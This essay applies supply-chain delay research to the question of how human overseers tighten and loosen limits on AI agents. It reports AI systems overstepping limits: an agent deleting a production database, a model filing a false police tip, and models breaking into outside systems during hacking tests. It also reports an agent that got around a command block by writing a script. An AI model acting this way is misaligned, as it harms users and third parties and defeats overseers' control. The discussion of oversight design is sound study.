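# Do human overseers swing between too much and too little restriction of AI?

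## The question, and why delay matters to it

AI agents are programs that use a language model to run commands, edit files, fill in web forms and operate other software on a person's behalf. Limits on what an agent may do range from a prompt that makes it wait for approval to a law that covers a whole class of systems. The people who set these limits can tighten them after an accident or relax them when they get in the way of the work. The question is whether such adjustments settle at a sensible level or swing back and forth between too little restriction and too much. This is a problem of control under delay, which management scientists have studied in factories and supply chains since the 1950s. They have found that people who must wait to see the effect of a correction often forget that they have made it, and make it again.

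On the night of 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club, was moving a website using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent ran a command that deletes everything listed in a certain file, which at that moment included his live course platform. The command erased two and a half years of students' homework and projects, along with the automatic backups. Amazon's cloud service found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. By then, according to *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, he had withdrawn the agent's permissions for this kind of work. The agent can no longer run commands or write files for such work, and he reads every plan and runs it himself.

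Nobody can yet tell whether that was enough or too much. Grigorev added deletion protection, separate backups and a nightly test of those backups at about the same time, so a year without another deletion would not show which change had prevented one. The changes might not have prevented anything, since agents seldom delete databases anyway. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he said he had been running the agent in a mode that skips permission checks. For infrastructure work, he had therefore gone from almost no restriction to almost complete restriction within a day. He also doubted that blocking single commands does much good, and cited a post about another agent that got around such a block by writing a small script to do the same deletion. Yet he did not want to go back to working without AI, because it saves him so much time.

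### Who sets the limits

An overseer is any person or body that sets what an AI system may do. A restriction is any limit the overseer places on the system, and a permission is the opposite. Grigorev was the overseer of his own agent. Users like him mostly control the approval prompts. Claude Code lets its user choose when and how often the agent checks back before acting, as Fortune (2026) noted in its report on his case. Users also oversee agents in other ways. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who use such agents at work, 12 of them at Microsoft, the researchers' own employer. These developers set rules before giving the agent a task, planned the task with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. They also took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

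A company that deploys agents can control what they can reach. It can cut off network access, keep test systems and live systems in separate accounts, or force every change to a live system through one approval channel. Grigorev told Rootly that he would want separate accounts if he had a team for each service, but that they were not worth the trouble for one person.

AI labs decide how to test their models, which safeguards to add and whether to release them. After a run of incidents in the summer of 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a new automatic filter that watches for models trying to break out of a test environment. When the filter detects an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions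 on real websites. Its report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts these actions into four kinds and describes their effect in the world as minimal.

Regulators work through laws and binding rules, such as the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people keep meaningful control over high-risk AI. Dhanorkar and colleagues object that regulators who write such rules assume oversight is feasible without explaining how it would work in practice.

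The delay that matters for control is the whole time between a decision and its visible effect, including the time it takes to notice that effect. A user can change an approval setting in seconds, while a law may take years to write and years more to undo, but noticing can be slow even when acting is quick. On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved killing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026) and Anthropic's own report made the incident public about twelve weeks later. A more serious set of incidents occurred in tests of Anthropic's models' hacking ability. The earliest dated from April, but Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts some three months later, on 23 July, and stopped all such tests that same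 day.

### The shower and the diner

The vocabulary for such situations comes from system dynamics, the study of how quantities change when people react to them. A stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down over time and that someone tries to hold at a target, such as the goods in a warehouse or the money in a bank account. *Booms, Busts, and Beer* (Sterman 2015), a survey by a management scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, points out that a stock changes only through what flows in and what flows out. A manager compares the stock with the target and adjusts a flow to close the gap, and the new level of the stock guides the next adjustment. Engineers call this loop negative feedback because it shrinks the gap.

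Sterman's example of how the loop goes wrong is a hotel shower. A guest finds the water freezing, so he turns up the hot tap. The water is still cold, so he turns the tap up again. At last it feels right and he steps in, but a second later he jumps out scalded. Each turn of the tap had worked, but the hotter water was still on its way through the pipe when he decided he needed more. If he now wrenches the tap back, and back again because the water is still too hot, he will soon be freezing. This repeated overshooting of a target in both directions is called oscillation.

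The hot water in the pipe is an example of a supply line, meaning corrections that someone has ordered but that have not yet arrived. An earlier paper, *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), shows why supply lines matter by comparing two tasks. Someone hammering a nail can follow a simple rule: if the nail still sticks out, hit it. The rule works because each blow takes effect at once. A diner following the same rule in a restaurant would order dinner every time the waiter passed and he was still hungry. Because the food takes time to arrive, he would keep ordering dinners until the first plate came, and the rest would then pile up behind it.

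Sterman put this into an ordering rule with three motives. People replace what they expect to lose from the stock, they try to close the gap between stock and target, and they allow, more or less, for what is already on its way. In a slightly simplified form:

orders = expected losses + α × (target − stock − β × supply line)

Orders cannot fall below zero. The response strength α is the fraction of the gap that a person tries to close each period. The supply-line weight β is the share of the supply line that the person takes into account, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

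Suppose the diner wants one dinner, tries to close the whole gap each time (α = 1), and sees the waiter four times before any food comes. With β at 1 he orders once and then stops, since the dinner on order already fills the gap. With β at 0 he orders four dinners. With β at 0.5 he remembers what he has ordered but gives it too little weight, so he orders one dinner, then half of one, then a quarter, then an eighth, and ends up with nearly twice what he wanted.

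### Delay that people count and delay that they ignore

Delay is necessary for oscillation but not sufficient. The kitchen is equally slow in all three versions of the dinner, yet only the diner who counts his whole order gets what he wanted. Sterman's 2015 survey shows the same thing with a simulated factory that takes eight weeks to make its product and faces a sudden, lasting 20 per cent rise in demand. Inventory falls at first because the managers cannot get more goods that week. They start extra production, which peaks about four weeks later at more than 42 per cent above its old level, over twice the rise in demand. Production then subsides, and inventory climbs to its new target without oscillating, because the managers count the goods in process and cut back as soon as enough are under way.

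That surge in production was not a mistake, because inventory had to grow and could do so only if the factory made more than it shipped for a while. Similarly, a competent overseer of AI who needed to catch up would add a burst of restrictions after an incident and then few for a time, so that pattern alone doesn't show overcorrection. Overcorrection means making a larger correction than the information available at the time supported. Showing that it happened requires knowing what the overseer could have known and which earlier changes had yet to show their effect.

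The 1987 paper adds that a person who counts the supply line in full can respond strongly and quickly without destabilizing the system. So overseers need not act slowly to avoid swings. A laboratory that stops its tests within hours may be acting well, provided it accounts for what it has stopped when it decides what to do next.

In the beer game, an inventory exercise described in the next section, players on average took only about a third of the supply line (orders placed but not yet received) into account. Yet people who buy a car for delivery in four weeks don't buy a second one the next day because the first hasn't arrived. Sterman's explanation is that people have to learn to allow for delays, and that they learn it where feedback is quick and the cause of an error is clear. Most people don't scald themselves at home, because they know where to set the tap. In business and public policy,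 feedback may arrive only after the person in charge has left the job. AI oversight looks more like using a hotel tap than the one at home, since a new model can replace the old one before anyone has learned how the old one behaves.

The terms carry over to AI roughly as follows. The last column is an analogy, and no one has measured it.

| Term | Shower | Restaurant | AI oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
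| Stock | Water temperature | Food in the stomach | Risk from what the agent does |
| Target | Comfortable warmth | A full stomach | Tolerable risk, at a bearable cost in lost work |
| Correction | Turning the tap | Ordering dinner | Adding or lifting a restriction |
| Delay | Time in the pipe | Time in the kitchen | Time until the effect on the agent's conduct becomes visible |
| Supply line | Water already in the pipe | Dinners not yet served | Pending changes: restrictions or relaxations whose effects nobody can see yet |

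The comparison is inexact in one respect. A dinner on order has not arrived, whereas a new approval prompt takes effect as soon as the user switches it on, but the user learns only later how well it works. Sterman's account allows for this, since it includes delays in perceiving a stock as well as delays in changing it. An overseer who acts on out-of-date information can overshoot just as the hotel guest does.

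### Three possible answers

One answer is that overseers will swing repeatedly between too much and too little restriction. After an incident, they tighten restrictions, see no improvement yet, and tighten them again, until the agents are hardly worth using. Then they loosen restrictions step by step, and go past the point of safety because the harm from the earlier steps is not yet visible.

Restrictions may instead loosen gradually and tighten suddenly after incidents. Most approvals turn out to have been unnecessary, so people stop reading requests closely and grant wider permissions little by little until something breaks. This pattern can arise without anyone ever restricting the agents too much.

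The remaining possibility is that tightening after an incident is justified or political. An incident can reveal something new about what agents can do or are inclined to do, and a stricter rule is then the right response. Officials and executives may instead tighten rules because voters, customers or courts expect it, even though they know what measures they have already started.

All three predict that restrictions tighten after an incident, so even a long record of tightening cannot distinguish between them. Distinguishing them requires evidence of whether the overseer later loosens the restrictions, by how much, and whether the effects of the earlier changes were visible by then.

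Much of the argument that overseers swing between too much and too little restriction rests on laboratory experiments that did not involve AI. In an early experiment by Sterman, people made investment decisions for a simulated economy and neglected the supply line, meaning what they had ordered but not yet received. Sterman worried that this result might be an artefact of the setting, which was one reason he tried the beer game, in which people manage the inventories of a simulated brewery. They neglected the supply line there too, which is some reason to expect the same elsewhere. But the brewery players could count their stock every week and knew the cost of each case too many or too few. An overseer of AI agents has no such count of risk and no agreed way to value mistakes. Sterman wrote that whether managers allow for the supply line is "an empirical question in any particular situation".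 No known experiment has tested this for AI permissions, so applying the brewery results to them is an inference.

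## What the laboratory experiments found

Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, devised the beer game in the late 1950s as a classroom exercise to show management students how delays cause problems in an industry. Schoolchildren, chief executives and government officials have since played it. Sterman turned the exercise into an experiment by keeping the players' record sheets and using them to work out what each player had responded to.

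### How the game works

Four people play out a brewery's supply chain on a board, using pennies for cases of beer and slips of paper for orders. The retailer sells beer to customers, the wholesaler supplies the retailer, the distributor supplies the wholesaler, and the factory brews the beer. In each simulated week, every player receives beer, ships what the next player down the chain has ordered, records what is left, and places a new order with the supplier. Players decide only how much to order.

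Beer takes at least four weeks to arrive after a player orders it, or three weeks at the factory, and longer if the supplier has run out. Each case in stock costs its owner $0.50 a week. Each case that a player owes but can't ship costs $1.00 a week until the player ships it. The cheapest strategy is therefore to hold little stock without ever running short.

Each player starts with 12 cases, and four cases a week move through every stage. In week five customers start buying eight cases a week, and they continue at that rate until the end. Nobody announces the change. Only the retailer sees the cards that show customer demand, and the players may not talk to one another. Each player puts a dollar into a pot that goes to the team with the lowest total cost. Sterman told his players to expect 50 weeks but stopped them after about 36, so that nobody would run down their stock in preparation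 for the end.

Customer demand rises once and then stays constant, but the players' stocks and orders rose and fell steeply in all 11 games that Sterman analysed. The retailer's stock ran down first, then the wholesaler's, and so on up the chain. Players ordered more as their stocks fell, and at the worst point, usually between weeks 20 and 25, they owed an average of 35 cases. Then the beer they had ordered arrived. Stocks peaked at an average of 40 cases about five weeks after the worst point, and orders collapsed.

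The average team spent $2,028, compared with Sterman's benchmark of $204. He set the benchmark by simulating four players who had no more information than the real players and followed a simple ordering rule with the best possible settings. The swings in orders also grew along the chain from retailers to factories, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect. Customers never bought more than eight cases a week, but orders peaked at an average of 15 cases for retailers, 19 for wholesalers, 27 for distributors and 32 for factories.

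Sterman puts the cycle at 21 weeks, which matches the average time stocks took to fall and return to their starting level. A 36-week game therefore has time for one shortage and one glut. The beer game is good evidence that people overshoot a target in both directions, but weaker evidence on whether they would keep doing so for years once they had been through it.

### What the players left out

The ordering rule from the previous section takes this form in the game:

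orders = max(0, expected demand + α × (S′ − stock − β × supply line))

As before, α is the response strength and β is the supply-line weight. Expected demand is the player's forecast of the next order from down the chain. Stock is the number of cases on the shelf minus the number owed. The supply line includes orders on their way to the supplier, orders the supplier has received but not yet filled, and beer in transit. S′ is the player's target, which equals the desired stock plus β times the desired supply line. The "max" keeps orders from falling below zero.

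For each of the 44 players, Sterman searched for the values that brought the formula closest to the orders the player had placed. On average the formula accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in orders, which is high for such a simple rule. The best setting for both α and β is 1, which means counting everything on order and closing the whole remaining gap at once. The players averaged 0.26 for α and 0.34 for β. Sterman could estimate β for 40 of them. Nine of these players had an estimate of exactly zero, and only five counted more than two thirds of what they had on order.

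The player who ran the factory for a team called Grizzly had an α of 0.65 and a β of zero, so each week he ordered 65% of any shortfall and ignored what was already on order. Suppose such a player is 20 cases short. He orders 13 cases on top of his normal needs. Nothing arrives, so he orders another 13 the next week and another 13 the week after, for a total of 39 cases to fill a gap of 20. If he had counted what was on order, the extra orders would have been 13, then about five, then about two. In the real game, the Grizzly player's orders reached 50 cases a week and his stock later rose to 69 cases. By then the distributor was also overstocked and took only about five a week.

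The factory player on the Suds team faced a harder situation because the distributor raised orders to as many as 50 cases a week. But this player counted the whole supply line (the estimate was 1.05) and tried to close about a third of the gap each week. The factory's orders peaked and fell while its backlog was still growing, because enough beer was already on the way. Its orders also varied less than the orders it received, so a single player who kept track of the supply line could damp a disturbance that the others had made worse.

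Sterman's players blamed the customers. After the game he asked them to sketch what they thought customers had been buying. Most drew a wave that rose from four cases to a peak of between 12 and 40, then fell to between zero and 12. They complained that customers had led them to order more beer, then stopped buying just as it arrived. Some refused to believe the real figures when he showed them. Asked how to do better, many wanted better forecasts of demand. Sterman answered that even a perfect forecast would not save a player who ignores the supply line.

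The beer players were wrong to blame the outside world, because it had hardly changed. An AI overseer who says that the danger has changed may well be right, since new models do behave differently from old ones. The experiment is a reason to check that explanation against the overseer's own earlier decisions, but not to assume that it is false.

### One person, full information

Players in the beer game may have performed poorly because they could not see customer demand, could not talk, had little time and depended on three other people who were also making mistakes. *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (Sterman, 1989) describes an experiment that removed nearly all of these difficulties. Each of the 49 participants played alone on a computer with no time limit. They included management and engineering students, professional economists and several company presidents. The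 screen showed every quantity in the simulated economy and, on request, a graph of its whole history. The only unknown was what one group of customers would order next.

The participant managed the industry that makes machines. Its customers were the firms that make consumer goods and the industry itself, which needed machines to make machines. A tenth of the machines wore out in each two-year period. At first, the consumer goods firms ordered 450 units a period and the industry ordered 50 to replace its own worn-out machines, which together matched its capacity of 500. In the third period the consumer goods firms raised their orders to 500 and kept them there. The participant decided how much new capacity to order and was scored on the average gap between the industry's capacity and the production its customers wanted, with too much capacity and too little counting equally.

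The best possible response returns the economy to equilibrium within five periods and scores 19. Participants averaged 591, 31 times as much, and even the best scored 78. Excluding one outlier, the average was still 432. Only four of the 49 participants returned the economy to equilibrium within the 36 periods.

A typical participant ordered 150 units as soon as demand rose. Ten years into the simulation he was ordering 500 a period. Capacity then overtook demand, and although he had begun cutting his orders sharply, the earlier ones kept arriving until the industry could make more than three times what it had made at the start. He cut orders to zero and let the surplus wear out for 24 years. Eventually he let capacity fall too far, and a second cycle began, about as large as the first. This is closer to repeated swinging than anything in the 36 weeks of the beer game. Across all participants,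 however, the second peak in capacity was on average only about half as high as the first.

Sterman fitted a similar ordering rule to these decisions. In 27 of the 49 cases, the weight on the supply line was statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the supply line was shown on the screen throughout. Participants who reacted strongly to a shortage and took little account of what they had already ordered scored worst.

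Neglect of the supply line was only part of the cause. Whenever the participant ordered machines, the industry had to build them, so the order added to demand and made the shortage look worse. Sterman simulated the average participant's rule with this feedback loop in place and got large swings. When he cut the loop, so that ordering no longer raised demand, the same rule with the same weights brought the economy smoothly to its new level.

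The same degree of forgetting can therefore do more or less harm, depending on what else happens when the person acts. AI oversight may contain the same kind of loop, though this is a guess. An overseer who searches old logs more closely after an incident will find more incidents, as Anthropic did in the summer of 2026. The overseer might then take the higher count as a sign that the danger is growing and that still more restrictions are needed.

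### Taking away the good reasons to over-order

Economists had a different objection to the beer game, which was that orders can swing more than sales even when everyone in the chain is perfectly rational. A firm may order in large batches to save on paperwork, stock up when the price is low, or ask for more than it needs when a supplier is rationing goods. It may also raise its forecast when sales go up, and order extra in case they go up again. The beer game rules out the first three reasons, since orders cost nothing to place, prices never change and no two players compete for the same beer. It doesn't rule out the fourth, because a player who sees demand jump from four to eight could reasonably think it might rise again.

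Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, removed this reason too. They told 44 business students, in 11 teams, that customers would buy anything from zero to eight cases a week, with each number equally likely, and left the statement on the board throughout the game. The students played on computers for 48 weeks and earned between $5 and $25 depending on their team's costs. Because the odds were known and fixed, players could learn nothing about future demand from a busy week. In theory, each player should settle on a target and then order each week exactly what the player below has just ordered. Orders would then vary no more at the factory than at the shop.

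Croson and Donohue compared each player's orders with those of the next player up the chain, and the orders further up varied more in 27 of 33 comparisons. The average variance rose from about 11 at the retailer to 58 at the factory. The researchers then measured how far a player's orders fell for each extra case in stock and for each extra case on order. A player who counts both equally should cut orders by the same amount for each. On average, an extra case in stock reduced orders by 0.24 of a case, while an extra case on order reduced them by only 0.03. All 44 students gave less weight to cases on order than to cases in stock, and 18 of them tended to order slightly more when more was already on the way. Part of that may reflect streaks, since someone who orders a lot for several weeks will have many cases on order while still placing large orders.

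Six years later Croson and Donohue, now working with Elena Katok and Sterman, made the task about as easy as it can be. In the baseline experiment in their paper *Order Stability in Supply Chains* (2012), customers bought four cases every week. The researchers announced this beforehand, showed it on every screen and gave the 40 students a quiz, which all of them passed. The chain began in balance, with four cases at every stage and no stock or debts. A team whose members each ordered four cases a week for 48 weeks would have paid nothing.

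None of the ten teams managed it. The researchers excluded two as outliers because they ordered so wildly. In the other eight, factories ordered an average of 19 cases a week, although customers bought only four, and the average factory's highest order was 215 cases. The typical chain ran up costs of $9,151. The median β was 0.08, and the best estimate was zero for 30 per cent of the players.

Customers did nothing to upset the balance, so the players must have done it themselves. Croson and colleagues found that 72 per cent of players stopped ordering four cases before anything around them had changed, most of them in the first week. Usually they ordered two or three cases more. Their explanations afterwards were reasonable. Several had worked out that everyone should order four, but they did not trust their teammates to see it and wanted a few cases in reserve. One factory player complained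 that the others' orders "would jump from 6 to 200 and back to 4". A small precautionary order at one stage left the next stage short, and players who forgot what they already had on order made the swings larger.

Distrust seems to explain only part of the low β. A nervous player who keeps ordering to build up a reserve could produce the same estimate as one who forgets the orders already placed. When the researchers let target stocks rise with incoming orders and slower deliveries, they found that about a fifth of the players had been hoarding. In a further version of the game, the other three players were computer programs, and the participant knew that they would always order correctly. Orders swung much less, which suggests that distrust had set off many of the swings, but participants still neglected the supply line, with a median β of only 0.14.

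| Experiment | What happened to demand, and what players knew | Players analysed | Weight on the supply line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sterman, beer game | One unannounced rise from 4 to 8 | 44 | Average β of 0.34 |
| Sterman, capital investment | One unannounced rise from 450 to 500, with all other figures on screen | 49 | Zero or indistinguishable from zero for 27 players |
| Croson and Donohue | Random between 0 and 8, with the odds announced | 44 | About an eighth of the weight on stock |
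| Croson and colleagues, baseline | Constant at 4 and announced | 32 | Median β of 0.08 |

Across the three beer games, the estimates of how well people kept track of their orders fell as the task got easier, the opposite of what one would expect. The decline may mean little, because the researchers used somewhat different equations and different groups of people. But the comparison rules out uncertainty about demand as the main reason people ignored the supply line.

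Someone who knows that he forgets what he has ordered can keep his mistakes small by responding weakly to shortages. Croson and colleagues calculated how weak the response should be for each level of β and compared this with what people did. They found no sign that the players had adjusted, as those with a low β were about as likely as anyone else to react strongly. In a simulation with four players set to the median values of the baseline experiment, the factory's first peak was 16 cases. Lowering only α, from 0.47 to 0.28, reduced the peak to 10 cases and cut the chain's costs by 19 per cent.

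### How far the finding reaches

Sterman collected records from 48 beer games but excluded 37 because players had made bookkeeping mistakes. These mistakes were slightly more common in the games with the most extreme swings, and the remaining 11 games came from people who understood the task somewhat better than average. Croson and colleagues excluded two teams, including one in which a wholesaler ordered 30,000 cases in a single week though the retailer never ordered more than 36. Both sets of exclusions make people look steadier than they are.

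Most of the players were students, but Croson and Donohue also tried their game on 20 members of a logistics managers' association in Minnesota. They dropped one team of four, which had the worst result, because two of its members had colluded. Among the rest, orders varied more at the next stage up the supply chain in nine of 12 comparisons, and 15 of the 16 players gave too little weight to stock they had on order. Their swings were much milder than the students'. However, many of them had come across the game before, and they were unpaid volunteers, so the comparison can't separate professional skill from familiarity with the game. The results do suggest that whatever the professionals had learned, it was not mainly to account for stock on order.

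Outside the laboratory the error may take another form. Sterman doubted that real managers forget their own firm's orders, which are written down. He thought the error came from not knowing what other firms had started. When office rents are high, each developer knows what it is building but not what its competitors have begun, and together they build too many offices. If that is right, the experiments apply less to a single overseer with a good log of changes than to several overseers acting at once. An AI laboratory, a company that uses its model and a regulator may each respond to the same incident without knowing what the other two have under way.

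The averages also hide large differences between people. Estimates of β in Sterman's game and in that of Croson and colleagues range from zero to one. In *Individual Performance in the Beer Game*, Meyer and Purvanova gave a personality survey to undergraduates who had played online. Personality predicted some of their ordering behaviour, more so for wholesalers and distributors than for players at the ends of the chain. This variation matters for AI because there are few laboratories and regulators. An average over 44 players is a fair guide to what a crowd of users might do but a poor one to what a particular laboratory will do, because the people in charge may behave very differently from the average.

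People do not always overcorrect, however. Sterman describes a pencil-and-paper task in which a firm's orders rise from 10,000 to 11,000 units a week but production takes four weeks to respond. By then the firm has lost 4,000 units of stock, so it must produce more than 11,000 a week until it has replaced them. Of 225 graduate and executive students at MIT's management school, only 44 per cent drew production rising above the new level of orders. The rest let it climb to 11,000 and stop there, which would leave the firm permanently short of stock. Most people therefore corrected too little on paper, whereas players in the game, who saw the shortage every week and were charged for it, corrected too much. An overseer answering for a recent incident is probably more like the players than the students who did the paper task, but nobody has tested this.

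Other researchers have repeated and varied these experiments many times. *The Behavioural Causes of Bullwhip Effect* (2021), a systematic review, covers 53 studies, most of which build on the beer game. The finding is thus well established for tasks in which people order countable goods to meet countable demand. The less a situation resembles those tasks, the more the evidence depends on the capital investment experiment and a few others like it.

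### What practice changes

All the results described so far come from people who played once. Fu and Gonzalez, in *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making* (2006), had 20 people play 20 rounds each, so each person made 1,040 ordering decisions, compared with about 50 in a single game. Each participant played the distributor, and a computer ran the other three positions without adding any swings of its own. Demand rose, fell in two steps and then recovered. These changes always came in the same order, but their timing shifted slightly from round to round so that nobody could simply memorise the weeks.

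The average cost fell from $372 in the first round to $153 in the eleventh and $91 in the twentieth. Stock peaked at about 30 cases in the first round and stayed below five in the last.

Half of the participants thought aloud during these three rounds. In the first round, they talked about the stock in front of them and the order they had just received. They mentioned the supply line about 2 times on average, against 17 for their own stock. By the last round, they mentioned the supply line about 7 times and their own stock 5, and had begun to plan for changes they expected in demand. Sterman had inferred from the pattern of his players' orders that beginners pay little attention to what is on the way. Fu and Gonzalez's recordings support this more directly, because they show what beginners talked about as they played.

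They present their result as a refutation of Sterman, who they say believes people lack the mental ability to control such systems at all. But Sterman also expected people to learn where feedback is quick and clear, so the disagreement is smaller than they suggest. In the report on the capital investment experiment, he gave the example of drinking, where most people learn after a few bad nights that a drink takes time to have its effect.

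The participants in the practice experiment had nearly ideal conditions for learning. They faced the same problem 20 times within a short period, the other players were reliable, and after every round they learned exactly how much they had lost through their mistakes. Even so, they needed about ten rounds to make most of their improvement. Among people who oversee AI, individual users come closest to these conditions, because they set permissions often and see many of the results the same day. But they mainly see the interrupted work that too much restriction causes, and notice the effects of too little restriction only when something breaks.

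## The case that overseers will swing between extremes

An overseer can swing between extremes without panicking or giving in to pressure. Suppose she learns of incidents two months after they happen. For two months after she tightens her rules, the reports she receives still describe agents running under the old ones. When she loosens the rules, she learns of any resulting trouble two months late. If she forgets the changes she has already made, each further one looks reasonable when she makes it.

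The argument requires only that, so it applies to many kinds of systems. Sterman lists 14 with the same structure, including hog farming, office construction, blood sugar and social drinking, and notes that most tend to oscillate. AI oversight is not on his list, and whether it belongs there depends on how well its parts match those of the inventory task.

### How the parts match

Nobody can measure the risk from AI agents, so it is easier to track the amount of effective restriction. An overseer should raise that amount when the risk is too high and lower it when the restrictions prevent too much work. The right amount is her target, and a new rule is a pending change until she can see its effects.

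Restrictions lose their effect over time. In 2026 Anthropic found that some of its human reviewers had dismissed warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed training exercises in use for too long. An overseer whose safeguards weaken like this must keep adding to them, and it's hard to tell from outside whether she is making up for losses or overcorrecting.

Delivery times vary as well. In Sterman's example, builders finish houses quickly in a slump, when labour is plentiful, and slowly when every builder is busy. Safeguards can queue in the same way. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training exercises faster than it could check them, and each one that the automatic review flagged had to wait for a person to decide. People are slow to notice when a queue has grown. A study that Sterman cites found that American firms' expectations about delivery times for plant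 and equipment lagged 1.3 years behind the real times. An overseer who expects a fix in two weeks, when the queue has stretched the wait to six, may decide in the third week that the fix has failed and order another.

The beer game is a worse match for how overseers undo mistakes. A player with 40 unwanted cases has to wait for customers to take them, but an overseer can often lift an unwanted restriction the same day, so a period of too much restriction can be shorter than a glut of beer. The overseer can also lift too many restrictions, whereas the player can't order fewer than zero cases.

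Restrictions also differ in how much they achieve, and cutting an agent off from the internet may achieve more than 40 approval prompts would. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in its hacking tests in which Claude models had broken into the systems of outside organisations. The assessment concluded that the break-ins would not have happened if the test environments had been offline, as everyone had intended. When one change closes the whole gap, overseers don't need to make a series of corrections that they could lose track of.

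AI models can also change before a correction takes effect. Anthropic built a simulated version of the kind of test that had gone wrong. Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the break-in that worried the company most, was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. An overseer who bases her rules on past incidents may therefore be setting them for models that a laboratory has already replaced. Her correction could be too large even if she remembers every change she has made.

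### An illustration

This example uses invented numbers to show how large the swings could be. An agent can take 100 types of action, such as deleting a file or sending an email. At the start, 30 need a person's approval, and the right number is 50. Each month the overseer decides on a change that would close half the gap she sees, and the effect of each change shows three months later. The table first follows an overseer who ignores her pending changes, and lists the change she decides on each month. It then follows an overseer who counts her pending changes. A fraction of an approval can be read as a rule that covers only some cases.

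| Month | Approvals, pending changes ignored | Change decided that month | Approvals, pending changes counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | +10 | 30 |
| 1 | 30 | +10 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | +10 | 30 |
| 3 | 40 | +5 | 40 |
| 4 | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| 5 | 60 | −5 | 47.5 |
| 6 | 65 | −7.5 | 48.75 |
| 7 | 65 | −7.5 | 49.4 |
| 8 | 60 | −5 | 49.7 |
| 9 | 52.5 | −1.25 | 49.8 |
| 10 | 45 | +2.5 | 49.9 |
| 11 | 40 | +5 | 50.0 |
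| 12 | 38.75 | +5.6 | 50.0 |

The overseer causes the first overshoot in the first three months, when she sees the same gap of 20 each month and orders 10 new approvals each time. She has therefore ordered 30 to fill a gap of 20 before the first 10 take effect. In month 4 the number of approvals the agent needs is exactly right and she stops, but 15 more are still to come. She begins to cut in month 5, but the number keeps rising to 65 because her earlier orders are still taking effect. The cuts then overshoot in the same way, and by month 12 the agent needs fewer than 39 approvals. If she continues, the number climbs to about 58 in month 17. Each swing is a little under three quarters the size of the one before, so the number settles after a few years.

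The overseer who counts her pending changes also orders a change equal to half the gap each month, but she first subtracts from the gap the changes that have not yet taken effect. She orders 10, then 5, then 2.5. She reaches 48.75 in month 6 and never goes past 50.

The forgetful overseer in this example behaves worse than the average player in Sterman's beer game, who closed about a quarter of the gap each week and counted about a third of the supply line. If she behaved like that average player, the number of approvals would peak just below 51, which would hardly count as a swing. But if she also had to wait 12 months to see an effect instead of three, it would reach about 70. The argument therefore depends heavily on a long delay, or on overseers who respond more forcefully than the average player. The people in charge after a serious incident may well respond that forcefully, but nobody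 has measured whether they do.

### How strong a response the delay allows

Let x be the gap between the present number of approvals and the target, so that x is −20 at the start. For an overseer who ignores pending changes, with a three-month delay, the gap follows this equation:

x(t+1) = x(t) − αx(t−2)

Next month's gap is this month's gap minus a correction based on the gap two months ago. In the illustration, the response strength α is 0.5.

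If α is at most 4/27, or about 0.15, the overseer never overshoots her target. Suppose the gap has not yet shrunk by more than a third in any month. Then the gap two months ago was at most 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4 of today's. The correction is at most 4/27 of that older gap, and therefore at most 4/27 × 9/4 = 1/3 of today's, so the gap again shrinks by no more than a third. It keeps getting smaller without ever reaching zero. With any larger α, the overseer eventually overshoots.

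Above a second limit, the swings grow instead of dying away. Consider a gap that follows a ten-month wave, x(t) = cos(36° × t). Its change from one month to the next always equals −2 sin 18° times its value two months before, so the wave solves the equation when α is 2 sin 18°, or about 0.62. At that value the swings stay the same size. Below it they shrink, and above it they grow until the number of approvals hits zero or 100.

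The same reasoning gives the limits for other delays:

| Months until a change shows | No overshoot if α is at most | Swings grow if α exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 12 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

An overseer who tries to close a sixth of the gap every month, but waits a year to see the effect of each change, will swing more and more widely, even though a sixth sounds cautious. If the effect shows by the next month, she can close the whole gap at once without harm. The table gives delays in months, but they stand for the number of times she adjusts the rules before the effect of the first adjustment shows. If she takes into account all the changes whose effects haven't shown yet, she can try to close any fraction α of the gap, up to all of it, without ever overshooting, however long the delay.

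The equation also applies when several overseers act on the same problem. Suppose a laboratory and a regulator each see the gap of 20 and each try to close half of it every month. Together they act like one overseer with an α of 1, which is above the limit for a three-month delay. If both ignore pending changes, approvals reach 90 in month 5, and by month 9 the formula gives a negative number.

If two overseers each remember all their own pending changes but know nothing of the other's, the number of approvals still peaks at 65, as it did with the single forgetful overseer, and then falls to about 42. Sterman suspected that property developers lack the same knowledge of each other's plans, and this is perhaps the most plausible cause of swings in AI oversight.

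### Restrictions that take effect at once

One objection is that a change to an AI's permissions takes effect at once, unlike an order for beer, so overseers seem to have no supply line of pending changes to forget.

Late information has the same effect as late action, however. Write L for the number of approvals and suppose first that engineers need time to build each rule. The change that arrives next month is one the overseer decided on two months ago, when the number was L(t−2), so

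L(t+1) = L(t) + α(50 − L(t−2))

Suppose instead that every rule is in force before the next monthly review, but her reports are two months old. She is then trying to close the gap shown in the reports, 50 − L(t−2), so the next month's number is again L(t) + α(50 − L(t−2)). The equation is the same as before, so the swings are too. One month of building and one month of waiting for reports would also give the same result, because only the total delay matters.

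In the first case, the overseer forgets the rules that engineers have not finished. In the second, all the rules are in force, but she forgets that her evidence dates from before some of them existed.

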